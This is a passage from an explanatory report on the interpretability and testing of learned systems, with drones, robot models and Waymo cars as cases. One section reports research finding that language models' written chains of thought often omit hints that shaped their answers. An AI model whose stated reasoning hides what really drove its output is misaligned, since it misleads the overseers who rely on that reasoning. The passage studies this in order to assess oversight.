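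The loss in accuracy is hard to estimate. On a standard test with 200 bird species, *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lists 79.2% for ProtoPNet and 85.5% for a later design, ProtoPool. Schlinge and colleagues got 70.2% for ProtoPNet and 67.3% for ProtoPool, with training they describe as suboptimal. The ranking reversed, so training details may matter as much as the design. Schlinge and colleagues write that opaque models typically still do better on images, but their main results compare prototype networks only with each other.

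These networks are also less readable than the four steps suggest. For an average bird picture, Schlinge and colleagues counted 1,348 active prototypes in ProtoPNet, far too many for an operator to look through. Another design, PIPNet, had 68 and was more accurate, at 74.0%. All these designs still begin with an opaque network that determines what counts as similar. *Personalized Interpretability* shows a prototype that confused a bird's head with its wing.

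### Concept-bottleneck models

A concept-bottleneck model first scores a picture for named concepts, then computes its answer from the scores with a simple formula. For a truck, the scores might be 0.9 for wheels, 0.8 for a cargo bed and 0.1 for a gun barrel. An operator who can see a barrel could correct the last score, and the model would recompute its answer. Early versions needed people to label the concepts in every training picture. Newer ones often use a model trained on pictures and text, which measures how well a picture matches a written phrase.

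Such models can be quite accurate, but often by using too many concepts for people to follow. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, cite one that used about 50 concepts for each of ten classes, when about five is recommended. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a score may also contain information its name does not reveal, even if it predicts the named concept well. If the cargo-bed score also rises with mud in the background, an operator will attribute a high score entirely to a cargo bed when it is partly due to mud.

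Bénard and colleagues, most of whom work at the defence and electronics company Thales, reduce both problems by replacing the usual weighted sum with a sum of curves. Their method performed better than weighted sums that used similarly few concepts, including on overhead images, where objects are often small and good concepts are hard to choose.

A more basic difficulty is that somebody has to choose the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested models on artificial pictures of robots and left foot shape off the list of concepts, although the task required it. Three of the designs also use information from the picture that bypasses the listed concepts, which could in principle have made up for the gap. Even with perfect corrections to the listed concepts, none of the three beat an ordinary network. Developers turned to learning partly because they could not list everything that matters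 in a complex environment, and a concept list requires them to attempt much of that task again.

### Readable models in unfamiliar conditions

A readable model would be especially valuable if it also coped better with distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and in use. The evidence that readable models cope better is mixed.

*ProtoTTA* (Abootorabi, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) tested a recent prototype network on bird pictures degraded with noise, blur, fog and other effects. The network's accuracy averaged 51.9%, ranging from 36.5% with one kind of noise to 71.0% with warping. It gave the same answer as for the clean picture only 54% of the time. Such shifts can also activate irrelevant prototypes, so the displayed reasons get worse along with the answers. An observant operator might notice the odd reasons and distrust the answer, which would not be possible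 with an ordinary network.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, compared the two kinds of model more directly. They built an ordinary classifier and a concept-bottleneck model on the same underlying network, then altered generated pictures gradually or by switching individual concepts. On pictures of birds, the concept model changed its answer more often in every test, though only one of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On pictures from ten everyday classes, both models almost never changed their answers. In these tests, the concept model was no sturdier than the ordinary classifier, but not clearly much more fragile.

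*PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) reports that networks trained with labels for the parts of objects coped better with almost all kinds of image damage, and with unusual pictures such as sketches. This suggests that teaching a network about parts can help it cope with such conditions, whether or not people can understand how it works.

### Readable parts and unreadable wholes

A person can follow any single tree in Breiman's forest, but not the combined vote of 100 trees. Whole machines can have the same problem. Kwik and Van Engers point out that positioning or fuel-estimation software can determine how the targeting software performs, and that navigation and target recognition may share the same perception software.

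Suppose one rule sends a drone home when its battery falls to 30%, another picks the shortest route, and a small decision tree classifies whatever the camera records on the way. An engineer can read all three. On a cold, windy day the battery drains faster, so the drone turns back early, crosses a street it would otherwise have avoided, and classifies people there from an angle nobody tested. The engineer could probably reconstruct this from the drone's records, but would have had trouble foreseeing it. This opacity is milder than that of a large network, whose behaviour the engineer may be unable to explain even afterwards.

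A system can also have an opaque part without being opaque as a whole. The racing drone that won in Abu Dhabi had readable position estimates between its two neural networks, so its developers could trace its crashes to false accelerometer readings. This arrangement helps less in a weapon if the opaque part determines whether a shape is a person.

### Learning and randomness in use

Developers usually freeze a model before they release it. If it continues to learn in use, it is no longer the model that engineers tested, and two identical drones may behave differently after a week in different places. Kwik and Van Engers accept that continued learning can help a system adapt to an enemy, but warn that it makes the system less predictable. It also complicates any prior legal review.

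Abootorabi and colleagues measured some of these effects. An existing method, Tent, adjusts a small part of a network during use to make its answers more confident. It has no correct labels to learn from, so it can also make the network more confident in its mistakes. Tent raised average accuracy on the degraded bird pictures from 51.9% to 54.0%. However, in a setup that also let it adjust other settings, the answers matched those for clean pictures only 46.5% of the time, compared with 54.1% without adaptation, and the results varied widely between kinds of damage. The researchers' method, which adapts only when the prototypes match clearly, reached 60.1% accuracy and 68.7% agreement with the answers for clean pictures, so learning in use does not always make a model less stable. Engineers could also save a copy of the weights after every change to record which model was running at any time,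 although this would not show what the model would do next.

Deliberate randomness, as in the patrol drone that flies a random route, makes individual actions harder to predict but leaves the program as readable as before. If the drone records its random numbers, engineers can replay the flight exactly. They can also restrict the random choice to routes they have already approved.

### How strong the third step is

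The third step is weak for decisions based on meaningful measurements, such as which vehicle to repair first or whether a radar track looks like an airliner. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones would be, which seems reasonable here. The step is somewhat stronger for controlling movement, but mainly when the motors are at their limit, as in the drone races.

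When a model has to recognise objects with familiar parts in fairly clear pictures, developers can make its last stages readable, but the first stage stays opaque and it is uncertain how much accuracy is lost. The third step is strongest for recognising people and their intentions through smoke, rubble or bad light, because raw pixels, unlike a table of data, have no meaningful columns, and nobody has a complete list of the concepts that separate a fighter from a civilian. Even there, researchers have not yet found a fully readable model that performs well, but the evidence does not show that none can exist.

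## Can a learned model's decisions be explained afterwards?

Engineers who cannot build a readable recogniser can still use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation of an opaque one's output. The explanation is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what caused the output, but an unfaithful one can look just as convincing.

Suppose the network in the drone that classified radiators as people gave an infrared picture of a ruined flat a score of 0.95 for "person", and the engineers want to know why. They have four main kinds of tool.

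### Four tools on one picture

A heat map colours each pixel according to its influence on the score. In the simplest of the versions that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe, the influence of a pixel is the gradient, which is how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The map might light up along the radiators, and the engineers would learn that the network was not reacting to the curtains. However, when a score is already near its maximum, a small change to any one pixel may hardly affect it, so even decisive pixels can look unimportant. A version called Integrated Gradients therefore starts from a blank picture, fades in the real one, and adds up the gradients along the way. The influence of pixel i is

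(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα,

where S is the score, x the real picture, b the blank one, and α runs from 0 (blank) to 1 (the full picture).

Feature-importance scores divide the output among larger parts of the picture. Many use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and was meant for sharing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the parts of the picture, and the share of part i is

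φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of parts, v(S) is the network's score when only the parts in the set S are visible, and the sum covers every set that leaves out i. Say the engineers split the picture into two parts, the radiators and the doorway around them, and get these scores:

| Visible | Score for "person" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| Radiators only | 0.45 |
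| Doorway only | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.95 |

With two parts, both weights in the formula are ½. The radiators add 0.40 alone and 0.80 when the doorway is present, so their share is ½ × (0.40 + 0.80) = 0.60. The doorway adds 0.10 alone and 0.50 when the radiators are present, so its share is ½ × (0.10 + 0.50) = 0.30. The two shares add up to the whole rise from 0.05 to 0.95. The doorway matters mostly in combination with the radiators, perhaps because the training pictures had many people standing in doorways.

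The calculation requires a score for every possible set of parts. With 20 parts there are over a million sets, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample of them. The engineers also have to decide what "not visible" means. Painting over the radiators with cold wall may give a different score from painting them grey, and the network was probably not trained on pictures with grey holes in them.

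A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the output. The engineers might edit the picture so that the radiators stand further apart, and find that the score drops to 0.2. This is hard to dispute, because it only records what the network did with two pictures. But other edits, such as cooler radiators or no doorway, might also have lowered the score, and the method gives no basis for choosing one of them as the reason. A computer search for the smallest change may also find a pattern of noise too faint for a person to see, which fits the definition of a counterfactual but does not help anyone fix the drone.

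The fourth approach is to examine the activity inside the network. The response to one thing is often spread over many units, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, allowed 64 features at a time, from dictionaries four or eight times as large as the layer. The engineers then check which pictures activate a feature most strongly and name it, for example, "warm upright shape". The name is a guess until they switch the feature off and see whether the score for "person" falls. Several features that feed into one another from layer to layer form a circuit.

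### Heat maps and the randomisation test

*Managing Expectations* (Mohan, 2022) describes a well-known case that shows why people want such tools. An image classifier recognised horses by the watermarks and copyright tags on the photographs, not by anything about the animals. A heat map works well for this kind of fault because the watermark is in a different place from the horse. It is less informative about the drone, since a bright patch over the radiators does not show whether the network responded to their warmth, height or spacing.

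Adebayo and colleagues found with two tests that some heat maps do not depend on what the network has learned. In the first, they replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and drew new heat maps after each step. A network with random weights has not learned anything about birds, so its map for a picture of a bird should look quite different from the original. The plain gradient maps did change, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, did not. In the Integrated Gradients maps, the pattern of positive and negative influence soon bore no relation to the original, but the bird was still visible because the formula multiplies the gradients by the picture itself.

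In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures, yet for a handwritten 0, Guided Backpropagation marked most of the digit as relevant. Adebayo and colleagues likened these maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any model or training data. An engineer who saw the outline of a radiator in such a map would learn that the picture contained a radiator but would learn little about the network.

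Later work qualified this result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put two objects in each picture and trained networks to identify only one of them. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. A good map of a single object on a plain background may look similar to a tracing of its outline, so the original test was probably too harsh on some methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that left the gradients unmodified, including one based on Shapley values, responded to random weights.

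However, a map can pass the test by changing along with the weights and still be wrong about which pixels mattered. All the methods that *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) compared passed a version of the test on artificial pictures, so the test could not show which was best.

### Features inside robot models

Much recent work concerns vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. Researchers only recently began to study how these models work internally, and *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) still calls the area significantly underexplored.

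An early finding was that such models contain features with recognisable meanings. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for units associated with words such as "fast" and "slow" in a model whose robot training had rewarded only movements. They then forced these units to be active while a simulated arm carried out ten household tasks. The arm moved about 28% further on average with the "fast" units than with the "slow" ones. This is better evidence than a heat map because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect.

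In a more drastic intervention, Grant and colleagues recorded a robot model's internal activity during one task and copied it into the model during another task with a different scene and instruction. With π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, the robot followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated trials. With two other models, it did so a little over half the time. On a real arm, the copied activity made the robot do the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random activity of the same strength did so in one of 48 trials.

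They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper there, on nothing or on the wrong block. Without the copying, the arm went to the object's new position, so the model could respond to the change. Grant and colleagues conclude that the copied activity represents places in the workspace rather than a goal such as "pick up the toy". This would help explain why such robots often fail when someone moves an object by a few centimetres. But they copied the activity into the last two layers of the part that generates movements, which is close to copying the movements themselves.

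Other results from the same work show how easily an internal study can mislead:

- A simple program could tell from the models' internal activity what kind of instruction they had received, with over 99% accuracy. Yet when the instruction told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. Information can be present in a model without affecting what it does.
- One autoencoder reproduced over 95% of the variation in π0.5's activity. When the researchers ran the robot on the reproduced activity, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, because the autoencoder had averaged away the differences between the steps of a movement.
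- Switching off a single feature often changed nothing. Other features may have carried the same information, so a feature that seems to have no effect could still be part of the cause.

### What language models write about their reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is in plain words and needs no extra tool, so it would be an ideal explanation if it were faithful to how the model reached its answer. To test this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint, such as a statement that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

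A model's written reasoning often fails to mention a hint that influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young gave the same kinds of hint to 12 models with public weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A DeepSeek model from December 2025 had the highest rate, so newer models can do much better, though the rates varied with how developers had trained the models and with the type of hint. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers, so an operator who sees only the answer would usually miss it.

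These percentages are less exact than they look. Young had earlier applied three ways of judging the texts to the same 10,276 cases, and the rates differed by up to 12.9 points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A short text has to leave things out, and the steps it does include may be real. The objection is fair, but an investigator usually needs what was left out. If a drone's software wrote "warm, upright, the size of a person" and omitted that a message had described the building as occupied, the investigator would look for the fault in the camera rather than the message. Such omissions also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models answering ordinary questions had biases that their reasoning never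 mentioned.

Developers have also built driving models that describe the scene and justify a manoeuvre before planning a path. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several of these models on about 50,000 examples, then removed or altered one input at a time. The table gives the simulated driving scores over three seconds.

| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
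| Complete, with written reasoning | 92.4 |
| Decision in the reasoning replaced by an incompatible one | 92.2 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 92.6 |
| Trained without reasoning or camera images | 92.5 |
| Trained without data on speed, past movement and route | 79.2 |

The planned path hardly depended on the reasoning, or even on the camera. The models mostly continued the car's current movement, which may be good enough for three seconds of normal driving. When the researchers mirrored the record of the car's past movements, one model planned a turn in the opposite direction while its text still supported the original turn. This happened in every sample they inspected.

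Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *CausalDriveBench*. Across 13 models, accuracy on questions about what caused the car's behaviour was almost unrelated to accuracy in predicting its path (correlation −0.1). They also replaced two models' written reasoning with text that called for different behaviour. One model's path never changed, and the other's changed only when they hid the camera images, but they tried this on a single scene.

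Written reasoning does control some robots. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) gave a robot model a corrupted instruction but replaced its reasoning with what it had written for the correct instruction. This restored 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the bad instruction. Corrupted reasoning did the most damage in tasks where the words, not the scene, determined the goal. That fits the driving results, since a car's speed and past path already indicate most of what it will do next. So whether the text matters has to be tested for each model and type of task.

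Developers can also train for better reasoning. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) first showed that extra training could improve a driving model's path without improving its reasoning. The researchers then rewarded a model for consistency at five points, including between the camera image and the description of the scene, and between the stated justification and the path. They tested it on images edited to create rare situations. If a model's stated reason for changing lanes is a fallen tree, it should drive straight on when the tree is removed. The retrained model responded to such changes 1.6 times as well as a leading alternative. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because a model could produce a consistent account and still compute its path in some other way.

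### DARPA's programme

The best-known attempt to solve the problem for military users was the explainable-AI programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Defense Department's research agency. DARPA planned the programme in 2015, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021. According to Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, the aim was AI that users could understand and appropriately trust. Some teams developed more explainable models and ways to present explanations, while others studied what makes an explanation work for people.

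*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a briefing by the programme's manager, lists what users should be able to find out: why the system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. Post-hoc tools mostly address the "why" questions. Knowing when a system will fail also requires knowledge of conditions it has not yet operated in.

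The programme did not produce a general solution. One team compared several kinds of explanation and found that none was clearly best. It suspected that users had trouble forming a coherent picture of the AI because the AI had no coherent model of its task. Another team concluded that explanations have to be closely tailored to the situation. It also found that many agents trained by reinforcement learning performed well but were extremely brittle and hard to explain. Mohan adds that the effort of interpreting explanations could make users perform worse. DARPA's work did turn explainable AI into an active research field, and by 2022 Sweden, India and the United Kingdom had announced military interest in it.

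### Repairs, investigations and new conditions

Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explanations are more useful to the people who design and troubleshoot a system than to those who deploy it. The evidence on explanation tools mostly supports this, because soldiers, unlike engineers, usually lack the time to test an explanation.

| Tool | In development | After an accident |
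|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Can reveal reliance on something irrelevant, such as a watermark | Shows roughly which region mattered, if the method depends on the model |
| Shapley values | Rank parts of a picture by influence | Divide one score among the parts |
| Counterfactual | Tests a suspected weakness on edited pictures | Shows whether a particular change would have altered the output |
| Internal features | Suggest a cause that engineers can switch on or off | May support a causal account, with much specialist work |
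| Written reasoning | Draws attention to odd reasons | Records what the model wrote, possibly without the real cause |

To reconstruct the radiator error, investigators would need the stored picture and the exact version of the network. They could then run the network on the picture again, move the radiators apart in the picture and show that the spacing affected the network's output. This would be good evidence that the network, rather than a broken sensor, caused the mistake. It would not show why training had made the network sensitive to spacing.

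It also would not show what the drone will do in the next building. Heat maps, Shapley values and counterfactuals describe how the network responds to pictures the engineers already have or can think of making. The engineers can learn more from an internal feature. If "warm upright shape" drives the score for "person", they can guess that stoves and boilers will cause errors, then test this and add such pictures to the training data. But the same network has many other features that nobody has examined, and some may become active only in conditions that nobody has photographed. Even in the work on π0.5, Grant and colleagues looked for the cause only after other researchers had found by testing that the robots failed when objects moved.

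## How can a system be tested for situations that nobody can list?

Explanation tools reveal little about how a network will behave in new conditions, so people learn this mainly by testing the network. Most other machines need far fewer tests. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives the example of curtain airbags, which manufacturers test in a laboratory at various temperatures and in various kinds of crash. An airbag that inflates properly at 0 and 20 degrees will almost certainly inflate at 10, because engineers understand the physics. They have no such theory for a network's answers. A network may classify two pictures of a ruined flat correctly and fail on a third that looks to a person like something in between.

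### What a run of clean trials shows

Suppose that a drone's software fails with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, testers can ask how high p could be before such a run became implausible. If "implausible" means a chance below 5%, the limit is the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

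Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the statistical rule of three, testers who run 300 trials without a failure can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show a rate under 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if one trial fails. The 95% means that if the true rate were 1 in 10,000 or worse, at most 5% of such tests would produce 30,000 trials without a failure.

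The approximation is poor for tests with very few trials, but the original equation still works. In the 2026 Ukrainian test of guided drones, even three hits out of three would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63%.

Kalra and Paddock, who wrote for the US research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a car does at least as well, its developer would need

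3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by then, also without a death, but by the rule of three this showed only that their death rate was less than about 200 times the human one. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, and that standard would still require about 64 million miles.

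A real fleet will have some fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring its death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A safer fleet would have to drive even further because it would have fewer deaths per mile. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough evidence that the fleet at least matches the human rate. Driving tests of any length cannot show that the failure rate is zero, which is one reason some engineers look to mathematical proof instead.

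### Dust in 2% of cases, or in 40%

The rule of three requires independent trials, and 30,000 frames from one video of the same truck are closer to one trial than to 30,000. It also requires that conditions occur as often in the test as they will in use, which is much harder to arrange.

Say a network that recognises vehicles makes errors on 1% of pictures taken in clear air and 20% of those taken in dust. Its overall error rate depends on how common dust is:

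| Share of pictures with dust | Errors from clear air | Errors from dust | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 × 1% = 0.98% | 0.02 × 20% = 0.40% | 1.4% |
| 40% | 0.60 × 1% = 0.60% | 0.40 × 20% = 8.00% | 8.6% |

The network is the same in both rows. An army that tested it at the first location and used it at the second would get about six times as many errors as it expected, even if the test was large and honestly run. Testing on more pictures from the first location would only make the 1.4% estimate more precise.

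Testers can avoid this by reporting the two error rates separately, so that a commander can work out the overall rate for any region. They would need to collect extra pictures in dust, since a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20. But they would also have to think of testing in dust, and in dust combined with other conditions. Ten such conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, so 30,000 clean trials for each combination would total about 31 million.

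Repeatedly testing and adjusting a system at one site can make it perform worse elsewhere. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon trained on many kinds of terrain but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. Each time it does badly there, the engineers adjust it and test it again. Its results at the test site improve, partly because the engineers are now fitting it to that site, but its performance may suffer in the tropics, where nobody has tested it. The engineers could reserve a second site for a single final test, but once they adjust the system in response to that test, they are tuning it to the second site too.

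An opponent can change how often each condition occurs. If condition c has error rate e(c) and makes up a share w(c) of all cases, the overall error rate is the sum of w(c) × e(c). The weather doesn't depend on the network's weaknesses, but an enemy who has noticed that the drone fails in dust can drive trucks along dirt tracks whenever it appears. The share of dust then approaches 100%, and the overall error rate approaches the 20% rate for dust. The enemy may also discover that combining dust with netting raises the error rate to 60%. Against such an enemy, the worst error rate among the conditions the enemy can create matters more than the average, and random sampling is a poor way to find it. A red team, a group whose job is to make the system fail, is more likely to find it. If the red team finds no weakness, that is some reassurance, but testers can't convert it into a figure such as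 3/n.

### Operational design domains

Developers can narrow the problem by specifying an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. For a driverless car, these might be certain districts, roads, speeds and kinds of weather, and testers need to sample only from those. The domain can also have legal force. The robotaxi company Waymo told a Californian regulator in its *Advice Letter 0004* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had approved a larger domain on 21 November 2025, with San Diego and Sacramento among the additions.

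The limits are useful only if the system stays within them. A car can reject a trip to a district outside its domain because it can determine its position. It may have more difficulty staying within its limits when conditions change on the way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes an empty Waymo car that encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road in April 2026. The road was presumably within the car's domain before it rained.

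The problem is worse for weapons. A commander can restrict a drone to clear air and open ground, but after launch the target may drive into a village or the wind may rise. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study from the US research centre CNA, lists a mission's duration and geographic extent as separate risks, because a long or wide-ranging flight can invalidate the assessment made before it.

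### Waymo on city streets

Waymo's driverless cars have by far the fullest public record of any learned system operating among people. Waymo reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is roughly 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had more than 1,000, and the difference is far too large to be chance. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent.

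Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that the law requires and published the data so that others can repeat the calculation. An independent study by IIHS, a safety institute funded by American insurers, found a similar pattern. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, and excludes incidents too minor for a person to report to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of the remaining incidents per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin the rate was 4% higher on a small sample. The institute could not make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors, because they do not publish their mileage.

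An opaque system can therefore be much safer than people over a wide range of situations, many of which nobody listed in advance. This is strong evidence against the view that opacity alone makes a machine too dangerous to use.

The record is less informative about deaths. Waymo's mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies to a single unchanged system with no deaths, and Waymo considers its mileage too small for a separate comparison of fatal crashes. The mileage also combines many versions of Waymo's software. Even at 5 million miles a week, one version would need more than a year to cover 275 million miles, and Waymo updates its cars more often than that. The comparison also does not cover freeways or cities with much snow. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.

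Most of the evidence also came from cars that were already on the road carrying passengers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) sets out a case for accepting this, since cars released early might improve faster and save more lives overall, though a bad crash might turn the public against them. An army could also learn from early use, but some of the lessons would come from strikes on the wrong people.

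### Waymo on freeways

Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that a Waymo engineering director had mentioned beforehand that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. Waymo had therefore thought of the situations that later caused trouble.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) contains Waymo's account of the first incidents and of the software update meant to prevent more. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (Infobae, 2026) report what happened in the autumn.

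| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars near San Francisco drive between cones into closed lanes; Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software of all 3,871 affected cars, and freeway rides start again on 25 June |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
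| 6 November | Waymo changes its operating limits to keep cars away from freeway closures |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company pauses freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo recalls 4,488 cars, still without a software fix for closed lanes |

On 6 November, a car also tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because workers were present in the zones they entered (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

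None of the 11 incidents in closed lanes that autumn caused a collision or an injury. They don't show that Waymo is more dangerous on freeways than human drivers, who also drive into roadworks. To judge that, we would need to know how many closures the cars handled correctly and how often people make the same mistake. Waymo has not yet published a freeway comparison because it has driven too few miles there.

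The incidents show how hard it was to predict the effect of a repair. The June update was supposed to make the cars better at recognising construction zones, give these zones priority over other freeway hazards, and slow the cars down. Waymo wrongly judged this sufficient to resume driverless rides. It then expected its changes of 6 November to reduce the risk further, but three new incidents followed within three days. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV specifically noted that the November incidents followed earlier corrections and a restriction.

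Waymo also updated its software in late 2025 after its cars had passed stopped school buses with flashing lights. But most of the violations the regulator is now investigating came after the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Opacity probably made the freeway repair harder, although the public documents are not conclusive. In its filing, Waymo attributes the May incidents to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. These faults need different repairs, and in a readable program an engineer could check which had occurred. However, Waymo has far more detailed records than it publishes, and may know which fault occurred in each car.

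The record can be good even though the repair failed, because closed lanes are a tiny part of all driving. Even if every car failed at every closure, the average for a whole city might hardly change. A network can score well overall and badly in dust for the same reason.

### Simulation

A simulator can run 30,000 flights overnight and produce dust, netting and broken sensors in any combination without endangering anyone. It is particularly good for finding failures, because a search program can keep altering the scene until the simulated drone makes a mistake. Engineers can then try to reproduce the mistake with a real drone.

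Simulation is less good for showing that failures are rare. After 30,000 clean simulated flights, the rule of three puts the failure rate in the simulator below 1 in 10,000, but the rate in the real world may be quite different. The learned racing controller finished every simulated flight but only 85% of real ones, even on a fixed track with external cameras. A simulator of a ruined city would also have to reproduce how warm metal looks to an infrared camera through smoke. Its programmers would have to think of putting several radiators close together, so a situation missing from the testers' list is likely to be missing from the simulator too.

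Testing a system on recorded events partly solves this problem. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its own software in simulation. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful because such crashes are too rare for Waymo to study on the road. But they cover only situations in which people crashed, and a car that drives between two cones into a closed lane to avoid a hazard may be making a mistake that few people make.

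### Why armies have less to go on

No army has an operating record like Waymo's, because in peacetime its weapons are seldom fired, and never at a real enemy. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) notes that live-fire data are scarce and expensive, and that future battlefields may contain situations nobody has met. Armies' existing data are often unrepresentative, for instance when they come from desert exercises and the next war is in a jungle. A war produces plenty of footage, but it covers one region and one enemy, and that enemy then adapts.

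Retraining makes the shortage worse. Strictly speaking, each version that a Ukrainian company retrains to keep up with Russian camouflage is an untested system, and it may have lost some of the old version's abilities. Engineers can rerun a new version on all their stored pictures within hours, which will catch many accidental losses, but they can't repeat test flights that quickly. If a company manages 50 test flights between one version and the next, and all of them succeed, it can claim only that the failure rate is below about 6%. A slower schedule would allow more tests, but the company would meanwhile be sending out drones that no longer recognise the enemy's vehicles, which during a war may well seem a larger risk than using a less tested version.

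In the United States, the Defense Department introduced a special review for autonomous weapons in 2012, partly to reduce the probability of failures that lead to unintended attacks. Stumborg and colleagues reported in 2021 that nobody had yet put forward a weapon that required this review. They compiled 565 questions for developers and commanders, and recommended that tests represent the depth, breadth and complexity of the intended environment as far as practicable. This recommendation is sensible, but it leaves open what to do when tests can represent only a small part of that environment.

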